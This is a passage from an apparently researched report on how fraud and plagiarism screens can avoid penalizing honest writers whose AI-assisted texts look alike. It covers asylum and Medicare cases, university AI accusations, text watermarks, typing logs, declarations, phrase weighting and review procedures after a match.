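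AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, make similar wording less suspicious. Two patients with sore throats may have nearly the same symptoms, examination and treatment, and a scribe may describe both visits in the same format. Auditors can check these notes against appointment times, test results and prescriptions. They should be much more concerned by a note that records a knee examination during a video call about a rash, even if it resembles no other note. A scribe can also record an examination that never happened, so unique wording does not prove that one took place.

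Repeated text is sometimes correct. A patient's surgical history does not change between visits, and Medicare has relaxed its rules so that doctors can review and update some earlier information instead of rewriting it. A fair screen would ignore these sections and focus on the parts that should change.

### Accusations of AI use at universities

University cases often begin with an AI-text detector, but staff sometimes also use similarity as evidence. The University of Minnesota expelled a doctoral student after an exam in August 2024. Professors had put the exam questions into ChatGPT and found that the student's answers resembled ChatGPT's in structure and wording, including an abbreviation they considered unusual in the field. The student denied using AI during the exam and sued.

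This comparison has the same weakness as the chart in *Singh*. A good answer to an exam question may resemble a chatbot's because both cover the standard points. The professors could have learned more from the comparison by checking how closely the other students' answers, or answers from before ChatGPT, resembled the same output. An unusual abbreviation is better evidence than a shared structure, unless it also appears in the course readings.

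Courts have ruled differently depending on the evidence behind the accusation. In *Newby v. Adelphi University* (2026), a New York judge annulled a misconduct finding against a student whose essay Turnitin's detector had flagged, and ordered the university to clear the student's record. In *Harris v. Adams* (2024), a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to order a high school to change the grade of a student it had punished for using AI. Besides a detector's flag, the school had evidence that the student had spent far less time in the document than classmates had in theirs, and that the work cited books that did not exist.

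Both rulings concern whether a school acted reasonably, which is easier to establish than who wrote a sentence, so neither settles whether the student used AI. The cases suggest that a school's decision is more likely to survive a legal challenge when it has evidence that would be convincing without the detector's score.

### Burdens of proof and rights of review

| Setting | What a flag can lead to | Who has to prove what | Main protection |
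|---|---|---|---|
| US asylum | Loss of the claim and possible deportation | Applicants have to prove their claim | The three steps in *R-K-K-* and appeal |
| Medicare | An audit, refusal of payment or a demand for repayment | Doctors have to support their bills; the government has to prove fraud | Five levels of appeal |
| US universities | A failing grade, suspension or expulsion | Depends mainly on the university's rules | Constitutional due process at public universities; contract law and the university's own rules at private ones |
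| Universities in England and Wales | A failing grade, suspension or expulsion | The university should prove misconduct on the balance of probabilities | Internal appeal, then an independent adjudicator |

The formal burden of proof can matter less than it seems to. Even when a university has to prove its case, a student who says nothing about a detailed list of matching passages will probably lose. The asylum applicant is in the weakest position, because the government does not have to prove fraud. It only has to raise enough doubt for the judge to find that the applicant has not proved the claim.

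US law gives people no general right to have a human review an automated decision. Frankel (2025), in *A Role for Artificial Intelligence in a Politicized Immigration World*, points out that human decisions can be just as opaque, because immigration officials and judges often give little or no written reasoning. Frankel argues that AI could protect applicants from political pressure if the government used it to find deserving cases as well as suspicious ones. That would require very different tools, because the present text screens search only for signs of fraud.

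The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. When such a decision is allowed under a contract or with the person's consent, the person can ask for human review, give their side and contest the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a score can count as an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. An institution therefore cannot always avoid these rules by having an employee sign off on a score. A university whose staff read the two similar essays and form their own view would probably fall outside the restriction.

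Britain loosened its version of these rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 but kept people's right to contest a significant automated decision and have a human review it. Students in England and Wales can also complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator once they have finished their university's process. The office does not handle complaints about admissions, so it cannot help applicants whose personal statements UCAS flags.

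A British immigration case shows how much can depend on an initial software match. In 2014 the testing company ETS used voice-recognition software to look for people who had taken English tests on behalf of others. Staff listened to the recordings that the software matched, and ETS then classified 97% of about 58,000 British tests as invalid or questionable. The government canceled thousands of visas. In 2019 the National Audit Office, which examines government spending, concluded that cheating had occurred on a large scale, but that the government had not done enough to protect innocent people caught up in it. Frankel therefore goes too far in writing that the software flagged 7,000 students and was wholly wrong.

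In *DK and RK* (2022), a British immigration tribunal ruled that the ETS evidence was strong enough to require an answer from anyone it implicated. People who had taken the test themselves then had to explain a match with a stranger's voice on a recording up to ten years old.

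## Can provenance records show how a text was written?

Provenance records can sometimes show that a language model produced a text's wording, or that someone typed the text over several days. They are much weaker evidence of whose ideas the text contains, and they cannot show that it is true. They can still help someone who has to explain a match. The people accused in the ETS case could have answered the accusation more easily with evidence from the day of the test.

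### Wording, content and truth

Suppose an asylum applicant writes a true account of her arrest in Tigrinya, has a chatbot translate it, and submits the English version. Another applicant buys a false story from a preparer and types it out himself. A tool that only detects model-generated wording would flag the true account but not the false one.

Three questions therefore need separate answers: whether a model produced the wording, whether this person supplied the content, and whether the content is true. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (Las Vergnas, 2026) shows that even a full answer to the first can leave the second open. Two researchers could ask a model to write up the same argument and receive identical text, even though one let the model construct the argument and accepted it without checking, while the other developed it through a long and critical exchange with the model.

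### How a text watermark works

A text watermark is a pattern in a model's choice of words that readers cannot see but software with the right key can detect. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed one of the best-known methods. Before the model chooses each word, the program uses the previous word to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list, then makes the green words somewhat more likely. Because the lists change with the previous word, the model does not favor the same words throughout.

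Anyone who knows the rule can later recreate the lists and count the green words. In a text of T tokens, where a share γ of the vocabulary is green each time and the count of green tokens is G, the test is

$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

The z-score measures how many standard deviations the count of green tokens lies above the number expected from a writer who doesn't know the lists. One example in the paper has 36 tokens, with a quarter of the vocabulary green at each step. An ordinary writer would use about nine green tokens, but the passage has 28. Its z-score is therefore about 7.3, and the probability of a count that high by chance is roughly 6 in 100 trillion. A passage without a watermark scored 0.31, which is well within the range expected by chance.

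If a detector flags only texts with a z-score above 4, its false positive rate should be about 3 in 100,000. Among 10,000 applicants who wrote unaided, it would probably flag nobody. In a test on 200-token passages, this threshold caught 98.4% of the watermarked ones. Most of the misses were passages where the model had little choice of wording, for example because it was repeating memorized text.

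*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that the z-score is only an approximation and gives more false positives than the formula implies. It offers an exact test for lists drawn in a slightly different way. Repetition can also cause false positives, because the detector scores a phrase the same way each time, so a person who keeps repeating a phrase that happens to be green could look like a machine. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once. That helps within one essay, but a stock phrase could still raise the scores of all the applicants who use it.

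### Watermarks in current chatbots

Google built a watermark called SynthID-Text into its Gemini chatbots in 2024. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024), the company believed this was the first large-scale use of a text watermark. SynthID chooses words through a knockout tournament rather than a fixed green list. It draws several candidate words with the model's usual probabilities, and the secret key and the preceding words help decide the winner of each match.

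Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) illustrates the principle behind Claude's version of SynthID with the sentence "The weather today was cold and…". If "overcast" and "grey" fit equally well, a model normally picks one using a random number. The watermark replaces that number with one calculated from a key and the last few words. Once a text contains enough such choices, a detector with the key can tell that it probably came from Claude.

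OpenAI announced its own watermark, textGrain, in October 2026. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to mark eligible ChatGPT text by default only in the EU, though businesses elsewhere could switch the watermark on. Two applicants to the same British university, one in Berlin and one in London, could therefore use ChatGPT in the same way, and only the Berlin applicant's text would be marked. Claude's watermark applies worldwide, so the London applicant's text would also be marked if they used Claude instead.

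### Short texts, editing and translation

The table shows the results of OpenAI's own tests, with the detector set to a target false positive rate of 1%. The figures for unedited passages come from writing about psychology. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, gives the full results for edited text.

| Passage | Share detected |
|---|---|
| 200 tokens (about 150 words), unedited | about 80% |
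| 400 tokens (about 300 words), unedited | about 95% |
| 400 tokens in the editing test, before changes | 92% |
| The same, with 10% of words replaced by synonyms | 66% |
| The same, with 25% replaced | 17% |

Detection was much worse for mathematics, where there are fewer ways to say the same thing. Because length matters so much, a university would do better to check a whole UCAS statement than one answer at a time.

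A few edits can weaken a watermark so much because each word's score also depends on the words before it. If a watermark uses the four preceding words, a word keeps its original score only if all five are unchanged. Replacing one word in ten at random leaves about 59% of these five-word groups intact (0.9⁵), and replacing a quarter leaves 24% (0.75⁵). Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that their simplest watermark would still be detectable after 200 words in 1,000 were replaced, but that version allowed only green words and used one preceding word.

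A false positive rate of 1% is also too high for mass screening, because it would falsely flag about 100 of every 10,000 people who wrote unaided. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, a December 2026 announcement by the French AI company Mistral, reports detection rates of 91 to 95% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which would reduce the false flags to about ten.

A translation by Claude carries Claude's watermark, because Claude chooses every word. But translating marked text with another tool may remove the mark. Anthropic also says that light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's own choices to detect. So an applicant who writes a statement in Polish and has Claude translate it may get as strong a mark as one who has Claude invent the entire statement, while a native speaker who asks only for grammar corrections may get no detectable mark.

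### Why a perfect watermark would still flag honest people

Even if a watermark detector never made a mistake, treating a watermark as proof of guilt would penalize everyone who used the assistant honestly. In the earlier example of 10,000 applicants, half used the same assistant and 50 pairs had copied statements. If the assistant watermarked everything it wrote, the detector would correctly flag all 5,000 users. Even if all 100 people in the copied pairs were among them, 98% of the flagged applicants would have copied nothing.

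The companies' guidance does not support such a screen. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that a mark does not show that Claude was the original author, since people also use Claude to proofread, translate and summarize. Li Xiang, the first author of the textGrain paper, told 樊 that a watermark is only a lead for tracing a text and cannot show how much of the text came from a person.

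A missing watermark does not clear a writer of suspicion either. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* points out that someone could have Claude write a whole text, change a few words and pass the watermark test.

Watermarks may be more useful for interpreting a match. If two similar statements both carry Claude's watermark, both writers probably used Claude, so the similarity is weaker evidence of copying. In the earlier example, only 5% of matches between two assisted writers were copies. Copying would still be possible, because someone could use Claude to reword a friend's statement.

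### Who can check a watermark

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its text detector to the general public. Anthropic gives access to eligible organizations, including educational ones, and OpenAI to approved researchers and expert organizations. An accused applicant may therefore have no way to repeat the test. Rijo reports that OpenAI kept its detector off the public web because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives.

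Independent experts have the same difficulty. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to detect Claude's watermark without the key. The model repeated a sentence and then chose one of four words, and Desyatirikov checked whether its preferences shifted with the preceding text. None of the first ten setups detected a watermark, although Anthropic says the model is marked.

Experiments on a local model suggested one possible reason. If the watermarking program treats words in the user's request as already used, then when the model copies those words, the program leaves the next choice unmarked, and those are the choices the test measures. A redesigned test did find a shift in Claude's choices. But Claude had refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some versions of the test than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance.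 A university and the student would both have to trust the provider's detector.

### Signed metadata

Signed metadata is a note attached to a file and cryptographically signed to show who issued it. The main standard is C2PA, which camera makers and photo-editing programs also use. When Claude creates an image file, it adds a note that Claude made or processed the file. Unlike a watermark, signed metadata does not rely on a statistical guess, and OpenAI says metadata can carry richer information.

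But converting the file, saving it again or taking a screenshot can remove the note, and the note is also lost when an applicant pastes text into a web form. PasteTrace, the code editor that records how students work, tries to solve this by hiding identifying codes in copied text as invisible characters. McDonald and colleagues found that the codes survived most messaging apps but that email programs removed them, so a paste from a classmate's email would look like a paste from the internet.

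A signature can show that a particular company's software processed a file, but not how many of the ideas came from the person who gave the software its instructions.

### EU and California law

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that software can recognize it as artificial. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* gives the starting date as August 2, 2026. The law allows a transition period for systems launched earlier. Anthropic has added watermarks to many of its older models, but some of these models may not mark text reliably if a developer changes the randomness settings.

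The duty does not apply when a system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter what the user wrote. It is less clear how this exemption applies to translation, which changes every word but should keep the meaning. Companies may also mark more than the law requires. Stan (2026) points out in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that Claude's watermark can appear on text that Claude only proofread. An institution therefore cannot assume that a marked text received more than the editing the law exempts.

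People and companies that publish AI-generated text about matters of public interest have a separate duty to disclose it, unless someone has reviewed the text and taken editorial responsibility. According to Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm, a provider's watermark does not determine whether its customer must also disclose, though CEPA, a think tank, describes the two duties as if they were one. A newspaper may be able to publish an AI-written article without a label after an editor has reviewed it, while a private email that Claude polished carries a watermark. Neither duty would normally require an applicant to disclose AI help with a personal statement, though the university's own rules might.

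California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to offer detection tools and to embed disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio. According to CEPA, the act does not cover text, and the United States has no federal requirement to watermark AI content. An American university therefore cannot assume that a chatbot's text will carry a mark.

### Version histories and typing logs

A version history saves copies of a document as the writer works on it, while a typing log records each edit and paste. These records can help tell apart two honest writers whose finished work looks the same.

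The Argus study at Purdue University shows that a history can reveal a lot but has to be read carefully. Racovan and colleagues found too little evidence to pursue four of the 150 students with the highest scores for suspicious work. Some of the sudden bursts of code came from the assignment instructions, which students had copied into their files. Other students had used techniques the course had not taught, but so consistently that they had probably learned them elsewhere.

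Four in 150 is not a measured error rate, because nobody independently confirmed that the other 146 had cheated. The exam results also support some accusations less strongly than others. Students flagged on one assignment averaged 69.4% in supervised exams, fairly close to the 73.5% average for students with no flags, while those flagged on eight or more averaged 54.4%.

The PasteTrace trial was much smaller, but it shows what can go wrong with the records themselves. McDonald and colleagues received 24 flash drives from students in two courses, two of them empty. The students had permission to copy. Several cases were difficult:

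- One student pasted a large block of code from another project on the same computer, then spent about eight hours improving it. The researchers judged this to be honest work.
- Another pasted in a whole project and lost its typing history, and blamed a fault in the editor.
- A third typed out a program while watching a YouTube video. The log contained no large paste from outside, and only the unusually steady typing looked suspicious.
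- In one case the researchers could not decide whether the work was legitimate.

The third case is the most worrying for anyone who hopes to use logs on essays. A student who retyped a chatbot's answer in the same way would produce the same steady log as someone typing up their own handwritten draft, so the pattern cannot be used to tell them apart.

Other honest habits look suspicious. Dictation software can insert a whole paragraph at once, much like a paste. When an interpreter types for an asylum applicant, the log records the interpreter's work. PasteTrace treats any tracked paste between projects on a shared computer as plagiarism, so it could easily flag two siblings who share a laptop. Racovan and colleagues warn that a student who drafts in another program may paste in large sections of their own code.

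### Declarations of AI use

A declaration is the simplest record, and the only one here that relies on the writer's own account. It can describe help that no software would detect, such as a chatbot's suggestions about which experiences to mention. But it is reliable only if the writer is honest. Many applicants to the public policy program studied by Isley and colleagues probably signed a false one, judging by how many of them GPTZero flagged despite the ban on AI.

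Vague wording also makes it hard to answer honestly. UK applicants must declare that their personal statement "hasn't been copied or provided from another source", including AI software. Yet UCAS's *A guide to using AI and ChatGPT with your personal statement* says applicants may use ChatGPT for ideas, structure and readability, and notes that it may suggest ways to rephrase sentences. The guide also warns that "anything not in your words" could lead to a fraud flag. An applicant who accepts ten rephrased sentences cannot easily tell whether the declaration is still true. A form that asked separately about ideas, translation, grammar and drafting would be easier to answer honestly.

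Admitting AI use can also hurt the writer. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, note that people often associate AI use with poor quality and a lack of creativity. They still support disclosure, because clear rules could make legitimate help seem normal, including for researchers who use AI to polish original work in a second language. The admissions staff in Isley and colleagues' study gave lower marks to essays they suspected of AI use, so applicants have some reason to fear that admitting it would count against them.

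Suppose, for illustration, that an applicant has a 30% chance of a place, and disclosing permitted AI help would reduce it to 25%. If the university rejects anyone it catches hiding such help, the applicant still does better by hiding it when the risk of discovery is below one in six. A university that wants honest declarations therefore has to make the penalty for disclosure very small, for instance by keeping the declarations from the staff who score the essays.

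### Should writers have to keep records?

The strongest reason not to require typing logs is privacy. A log of a personal statement could preserve a paragraph the applicant wrote about an illness and then deleted. An asylum applicant's drafts might name relatives who are still in danger, or include a lawyer's advice. Collecting logs from everyone would expose many people's private information to investigate a few.

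Reviewing version histories also takes staff time. At Purdue, three members of staff spent about eight hours each reviewing the most suspicious students, with a median of 1.5 minutes per student. Without Argus's charts, a review took more than ten minutes. If UCAS's 7,300 flagged statements from 2023 had come with version histories, reviewing them at those speeds would have taken roughly 180 to 1,200 hours. That may be feasible for flagged cases, but reviewing every applicant would take far longer. Prose might also take longer to review than code.

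One reply is to make records voluntary and use them only in the writer's defense. Las Vergnas likewise recommends that people document selected parts of their work, and argues that this should not become compulsory surveillance. If an applicant's statement matched one from May, the applicant could show a draft from March without giving the university every keystroke.

A voluntary record may become compulsory in practice. Suppose 20% of honest applicants and 80% of copiers could not produce a version history. A missing history would then multiply the odds of copying by four (0.8 divided by 0.2). Staff who noticed this would have a reason to distrust anyone without one. But the same inference would be badly wrong for people who draft by hand. If 90% of the honest writers and 95% of the copiers among them had no history, its absence would multiply the odds by only 1.06. An institution that does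 not know how someone works should not hold a missing record against them.

It should also accept other evidence, such as handwritten notes or a saved conversation with a chatbot. For AI-assisted writing, the conversation may be the best evidence of who supplied the content, because it shows what the applicant typed before the model replied. Two nursing applicants with the same sentence about a grandmother's dementia could use their conversations to show that each had given the chatbot different details. The date of the conversation matters because someone could stage one after an accusation. Even a genuine conversation would not prove that the grandmother existed.

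## How can fraud screening avoid penalizing honest writers whose texts converge?

A fraud screen will wrongly implicate far fewer honest writers if it gives little weight to wording that many people share, and if staff treat a match as a reason to look for better evidence. Testing companies and programming instructors already do much of this, but with exams and code, so it is uncertain how well the same methods would work on AI-assisted applications.

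### Recalibrating on recent writing

*Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (Barlow, Nini and Manino, 2026) explains calibration with a weather forecast. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. A screen calibrated on essays from 2019 may still rank today's matches in roughly the right order, but it will probably overstate how strongly they suggest copying.

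An institution could recalibrate with the test described earlier, in which people answer its current question independently, using assistants as they normally would. The lower the screen's false-match rate, the more writers the test would need. At the illustrative rate of one false match in 100,000 pairs, 2,000 assisted writers would produce about 20 false matches, enough for a rough estimate. At one in 2 million, the same number of writers would produce only about one, and it would take about 6,300 to produce ten. A single university probably couldn't afford that every year, but a central body such as UCAS might. Using real applications instead would be cheaper, but some of the matches among them would involve copying.

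Barlow and colleagues point out that there is no agreed rule for how closely the comparison texts should resemble the case. The result also depends on which of the two disputed texts an expert pairs with the comparison texts. If the suspect essay is generic and its supposed source is unusual, random essays will resemble the suspect essay more than they resemble the source, so the same match will look less impressive when the expert compares them with the suspect essay.

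Barlow and colleagues also tested two ways of adjusting scores without a separate set of calibration texts. The better one beat the standard method in about 45% of tests, so it performed nearly as well with less data. But their method still needs reference texts, and it judges whether one person wrote two texts rather than whether one text came from the other. They tested it on material such as emails, reviews and tweets.

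*Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Pearson, a testing company, already recalibrates its software for finding memorized templates in English test essays. Staff run each new version on recent real answers, see how many it flags at different thresholds, and check a sample of the flagged answers by hand. After the first release, the detection rate fell steadily as people online warned that the "algorithm had changed" and recommended new templates. Each update raised the rate again until test takers adapted. This is good evidence that a screen needs regular updates, but Pearson was trying to keep up with cheats, and its checks do not measure how often honest users of the same assistant write matching text.

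### Discounting common material

Code checkers have long ignored material that students legitimately share. MOSS discards the instructor's own code and, by default, ignores any passage that appears in more than ten programs, on the assumption that code shared so widely is probably legitimate. For short assignments with many similar answers, its instructions suggest lowering the limit to three or four.

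A gentler method keeps common phrases but gives them less weight. The usual weight is the inverse document frequency:

$$\text{weight}=\log\frac{N}{df}$$

Here N is the number of texts and df is the number that contain the phrase. Among 10,000 statements, a phrase that appears in 2,000 has a weight of 1.6 (using natural logarithms), and one that appears in only two has a weight of 8.5. Two applicants who share five of the common phrases would score 8.0, which is lower than the 8.5 for a pair who share one rare phrase.

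The formula is closely related to the likelihood ratio. If an applicant copies another's statement word for word, the copy contains every phrase in the original. If the applicant writes independently, the chance that a given phrase from the original appears is about df/N. The likelihood ratio for that phrase is therefore about N/df, and the weight is its logarithm.

Adding the weights is valid only if phrases occur independently, and an assistant easily makes them occur together. If two stock phrases always appear in the same 2,000 statements, counting them separately multiplies the odds of copying by 25 instead of the correct five. Rare phrases also need care because, with hundreds of phrases in each statement and 50 million pairs of applicants, some honest pairs will share a phrase that nobody else used.

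ETS has tested a screen of this kind on spoken TOEFL answers. *AutoSSD* (Fauss, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes software that transcribes the answers and compares every pair, in tests that 10,000 or more people may take at once. The software first compares three-word sequences, giving common ones less weight. It then applies two other measures and flags only pairs that exceed all three thresholds. One of the two added measures ignores word order. It gives a similarity of 0.76 to two unrelated sentences, one about a dog called Rover playing ball in a park and the other asking for a ballpark figure on a Range Rover, while the three-word comparison gives them zero.

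Between November 2022 and March 2023, expert reviewers canceled at least part of a score in 29% of the matches on questions that asked for personal opinions, and in 48% of those on questions about a lecture or reading passage. The opinion figure was lower largely because test takers repeated the question's wording. False positives fell significantly once ETS filtered out that wording, though Fauss and colleagues do not say by how much. They set the thresholds low, aiming for a precision of about 50%, because an expert reviews every match. They do not know how many cheats the screen missed, because nobody reviewed the pairs it did not flag.

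In the invented example, half of the 10,000 applicants use the same assistant. Suppose discounting common phrases cuts the false-match rate between assisted writers to 1 in 2 million, but also lowers the share of copied pairs the screen catches from 50% to 40%, because some copies contain little distinctive wording.

| | True matches | False matches | Precision | Copied pairs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
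| Original screen | 25 | about 129 | 16% | 25 |
| Stricter threshold | 15 | about 13 | 54% | 35 |
| Discounting common phrases | 20 | about 10 | 67% | 30 |

With these numbers, discounting stock phrases does better than a stricter threshold on both kinds of error. It also cuts an assisted applicant's chance of a false match from about 5% to 0.3%, closer to the 0.1% for an unassisted applicant. The benefit depends on how much of the false similarity comes from stock phrases. If the false-match rate between assisted writers fell only to 1 in 500,000, precision would be 41%.

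Discounting common phrasing lets a fraudster hide in it, because a template that sells well becomes common and loses its weight. In the 2007 check of about 50,000 UCAS applications, 234 applicants told the story about burnt pyjamas. A rule that ignored anything in more than ten texts would have missed it. Inverse document frequency would have given the story a weight of 5.4 and the opening line about a fascination with the human body, which 370 applicants used, a weight of 4.9. Those weights barely differ, although any reader can tell an invented accident from a cliché.

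The institution could count how common a phrase was in earlier years, so that a new template's wording is not treated as ordinary just because many people bought it this year. It could also have someone read any unusual story that suddenly becomes common. Neither step would catch a copier who has an AI assistant reword everything distinctive. Dickey accepts a similar gap and does not pursue students who put more effort into disguising a solution than solving the problem would have taken. That is reasonable for homework, but an asylum story can be entirely false and still contain nothing distinctive, so finding that kind of fraud requires other evidence.

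### Comparing a match with assistant drafts

An institution could also generate drafts with popular AI assistants and check whether the drafts contain the wording that two applicants share. If ten of 200 drafts include the same sentence about "the privilege of caring for others", finding that sentence in both applications is weak evidence of copying.

GPTCollider, the tool behind Hao's method for exam essays, uses the same comparison for the opposite purpose, catching banned AI use. Hao reports promising results in practice but gives no error rates. Using drafts to explain an innocent match is still a proposal.

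The institution would need drafts from several assistants, using different instructions and invented life stories. When Gehring and Paaßen gave a model the same assignment several times, it produced very similar essays, so they reworded the assignment to get more variety. Applicants also vary their requests, and they supply different facts.

Two hundred drafts would reveal the most common phrases but miss most of the rarer ones. A phrase that an assistant uses in 1% of its drafts has an 87% chance of appearing in 200. A phrase that it uses in 0.1% has only an 18% chance, yet about five of the 5,000 assisted applicants would receive it. Finding an applicant's phrase in the drafts therefore helps the applicant, but failing to find it should not count against them. Generating 2,000 drafts would raise the chance of finding the rarer phrase to 86%, at a small extra cost.

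Drafts also go out of date. Zu, Fauss and Li (2025), in *Effects of Generation Model on Detecting AI-generated Essays in a Writing Test*, point out that people may submit essays from a different model than the ones a detector's developers used. Hao found that AI-text detectors trained on essays from GPT-4 or one of several related models worked well across that group but poorly on essays from GPT-5. A detector trained on essays from all the models worked well on each of them. An institution should therefore add new drafts with each major release and keep the old ones, since some applicants will still use older models.

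After a match, staff could give an AI assistant each applicant's basic facts separately and see whether it produces the shared sentence. They would have to leave that sentence out of the prompt and use a private version of the assistant, because an asylum statement should not go into a public chatbot. Even if the assistant produced the sentence, that would not completely clear anyone, since a template seller can use a chatbot too.

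### Looking for evidence of the fraud itself

*Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (2026) argues that detection should focus on the reuse of other people's ideas and text without credit. In the competition it describes, teams had to find a plagiarized document's sources. An identifiable source is better evidence than a general resemblance, especially if the suspect text repeats one of its mistakes. The University of Waterloo tells course staff who use MOSS to pay close attention to typos and other errors that both students made. AI assistants now correct many typos, so shared factual errors may be more useful.

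The best evidence depends on the suspected fraud:

- For a copied story, staff can check facts that only one person could truthfully claim. If two applicants both say they were the only volunteer on the same ward in the same month, at least one of them is wrong.
- For a stolen identity, they can contact the named person using details from another source. The air quality agency in California learned more from five replies than from the wording of 20,000 emails.
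- For a paid writer, investigators can look for receipts, or for files in which the same story appears under several names. A payment alone proves little, because many people pay for honest help with translation or forms.

Investigators of organized fraud already use this kind of evidence. Luceri and colleagues found that shared links and timing revealed coordinated TikTok accounts when similar wording did not. Outside criminal cases, the main obstacle is access. A university usually cannot inspect an applicant's bank records, and asking for them because of one similar paragraph would be disproportionate.

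Shared details can also point to poverty or displacement. Refugees in one hostel share an address, and a charity worker may complete forms for hundreds of them. Suppose 60% of fraudulent pairs share a contact address, compared with one honest pair in 10,000. A shared address then multiplies the odds of fraud by 6,000. But among pairs of applicants helped by the same hostel, half of the honest pairs may share an address too, and the multiplier is only 1.2. An agency that applied the first figure to hostel residents would overstate the evidence of fraud, as it would if it judged AI-assisted essays by how similar honest essays were in 2019.

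It would be fairer to compare an asylum applicant who used a preparer with that preparer's other clients. If all their statements include "fled in fear of my life", the phrase is probably the preparer's. If only two describe the same improvised weapon, screeners have a reason to ask about it. Even then, the preparer may have pasted one client's story into another's form without telling either of them.

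### Auditing false positives by language background

An audit checks whether the screen wrongly flags one group more often than another. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which develops a way to limit false positives in AI-text detection, warns that a limit that holds for the whole population may not hold for each group within it. Guaranteeing a limit for a specific group requires enough reference texts from that group and permission to use the personal information that identifies its members.

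Unequal treatment is hard to detect when a similarity screen produces few false matches. In the improved example, about 20 honest applicants have a false match. If 30% of applicants are non-native writers and the screen treats everyone equally, about six of the 20 would be non-native writers. But chance would produce nine or more about 11% of the time, and the true uncertainty is greater because false matches come in pairs. One year of results could therefore reveal only a very large disparity. To detect smaller ones, an institution could combine several years of results or compare how close each group's honest pairs come to the threshold.

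The audit should also use the threshold that the institution applies, because results at one threshold may not hold at another. In *Amplifying, Not Learning*, the same AI-text detector wrongly flagged 40% of formal essays by native speakers at one threshold and 5.5% at another.

Correcting a disparity between groups of writers usually means catching fewer cheats. *Watermark in the Classroom* (2025) tested a method of detecting excessive AI use that adjusts its reference essays for differences between native and non-native writers. The adjusted method was generally weaker at detection than one that pooled the essays, though it remained competitive.

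To audit a similarity screen by language background, institutions would need to ask applicants for their first language, since nationality is a poor guide to it, and keep the answers from the people who judge the applications. Researchers have done such audits of AI-text detectors, but none of the studies described here audits a similarity screen used on applications.

### What to do after a match

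Even in the improved example, a third of the matches are false. The share of innocent people is higher still. The 30 matches involve up to 60 people, and if one person in each copied pair took the text without the other's knowledge, only 20 of the 60 did anything wrong. A sensible response therefore starts with checks that cost the applicant nothing:

1. Remove shared material that has an innocent source, such as the question, a quotation or the applicant's own earlier statement. Compare the rest with assistant drafts.
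2. Have two people read both texts separately, then check dates and facts in records the institution already holds.
3. If the match still looks suspicious, send the applicant the matching passages and ask a neutral question about them. Allow time for a reply, and accept process logs or other evidence without requiring them.
4. If the reply leaves a real doubt, hold a short interview about the events in the statement.
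5. Impose a penalty only if the evidence shows deception, and offer an appeal to someone who was not involved.

The second reader matters because people often disagree about borderline cases. When two of Pearson's raters judged 4,000 answers, they agreed on whether a template was present 77% of the time. The kappa score, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement. Raters also tended to trust a template at first and recognize it only after seeing it several times.

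Reviewers should also read the texts before they see the score. ETS's software highlights matching passages, and the measure behind the highlighting agreed best with reviewers' decisions. Fauss and colleagues admit that this may be because the reviewers relied on the highlights. MOSS's website, *A System for Detecting Software Similarity*, advises that once a teacher has read the code, the case for plagiarism should stand on its own, whether a person or software found the match first.

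Each step can change the odds considerably. In the improved example, the odds that a match involves copying start at two to one. If the applicants share a false fact that is 50 times as likely under copying as under independent writing, the odds rise to 100 to one. If they instead produce separate early drafts, which honest pairs can provide ten times as often as pairs that involve copying, the odds fall to one to five, a probability of about 17%.

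Interviews are practical if the earlier steps have removed most of the false matches. Dickey estimates that ten-minute interviews with 100 students take more than 16 hours. At that rate, interviewing everyone in the 30 matches would take ten hours, compared with about 51 hours for the 154 matches from the original screen. Interviews with an interpreter would take longer.

Dickey thinks it is hard for people to explain code they did not write, but oral exams stress some students, and a cheat can rehearse answers. A personal story is easier to rehearse than code. An interviewer should ask the applicant what happened on the ward rather than why they chose the word "multifaceted", since a permitted AI assistant may have suggested it.

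In Dickey's course, students receive a penalty by email after a first confirmed case and have a meeting only after a second. Penalizing students before meeting them is defensible when an instructor has reviewed every match and the penalty is a few points that a student can contest. It would be unfair if the penalty were a lost university place or deportation. Asylum judges must already follow the steps in *Matter of R-K-K-* before relying on similarities between statements.

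Applicants also need to know the rules before they write. In *AI Literacy and the New Admissions Disadvantage*, Anderson (2026), who teaches writing to low-income applicants whose parents did not go to college, argues that admissions offices should be open about their AI-detection policies and procedures. ETS keeps some details of its screen secret so that people cannot evade it. A university could also keep its exact thresholds secret but publish what help it allows, what happens after a match and how applicants can respond.

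### Changing the task

An institution can also ask for something that is harder to copy, or where an assistant's help matters less. UCAS replaced its free-form personal statement with three questions, though mainly for other reasons. UCAS's *New personal statement to help level the playing field for disadvantaged students* (2024) presents the change as a way to help all applicants understand what universities want to know. In later feedback that UCAS published, one teacher thought the answers were less likely to be written or "overly tweaked by an adult".

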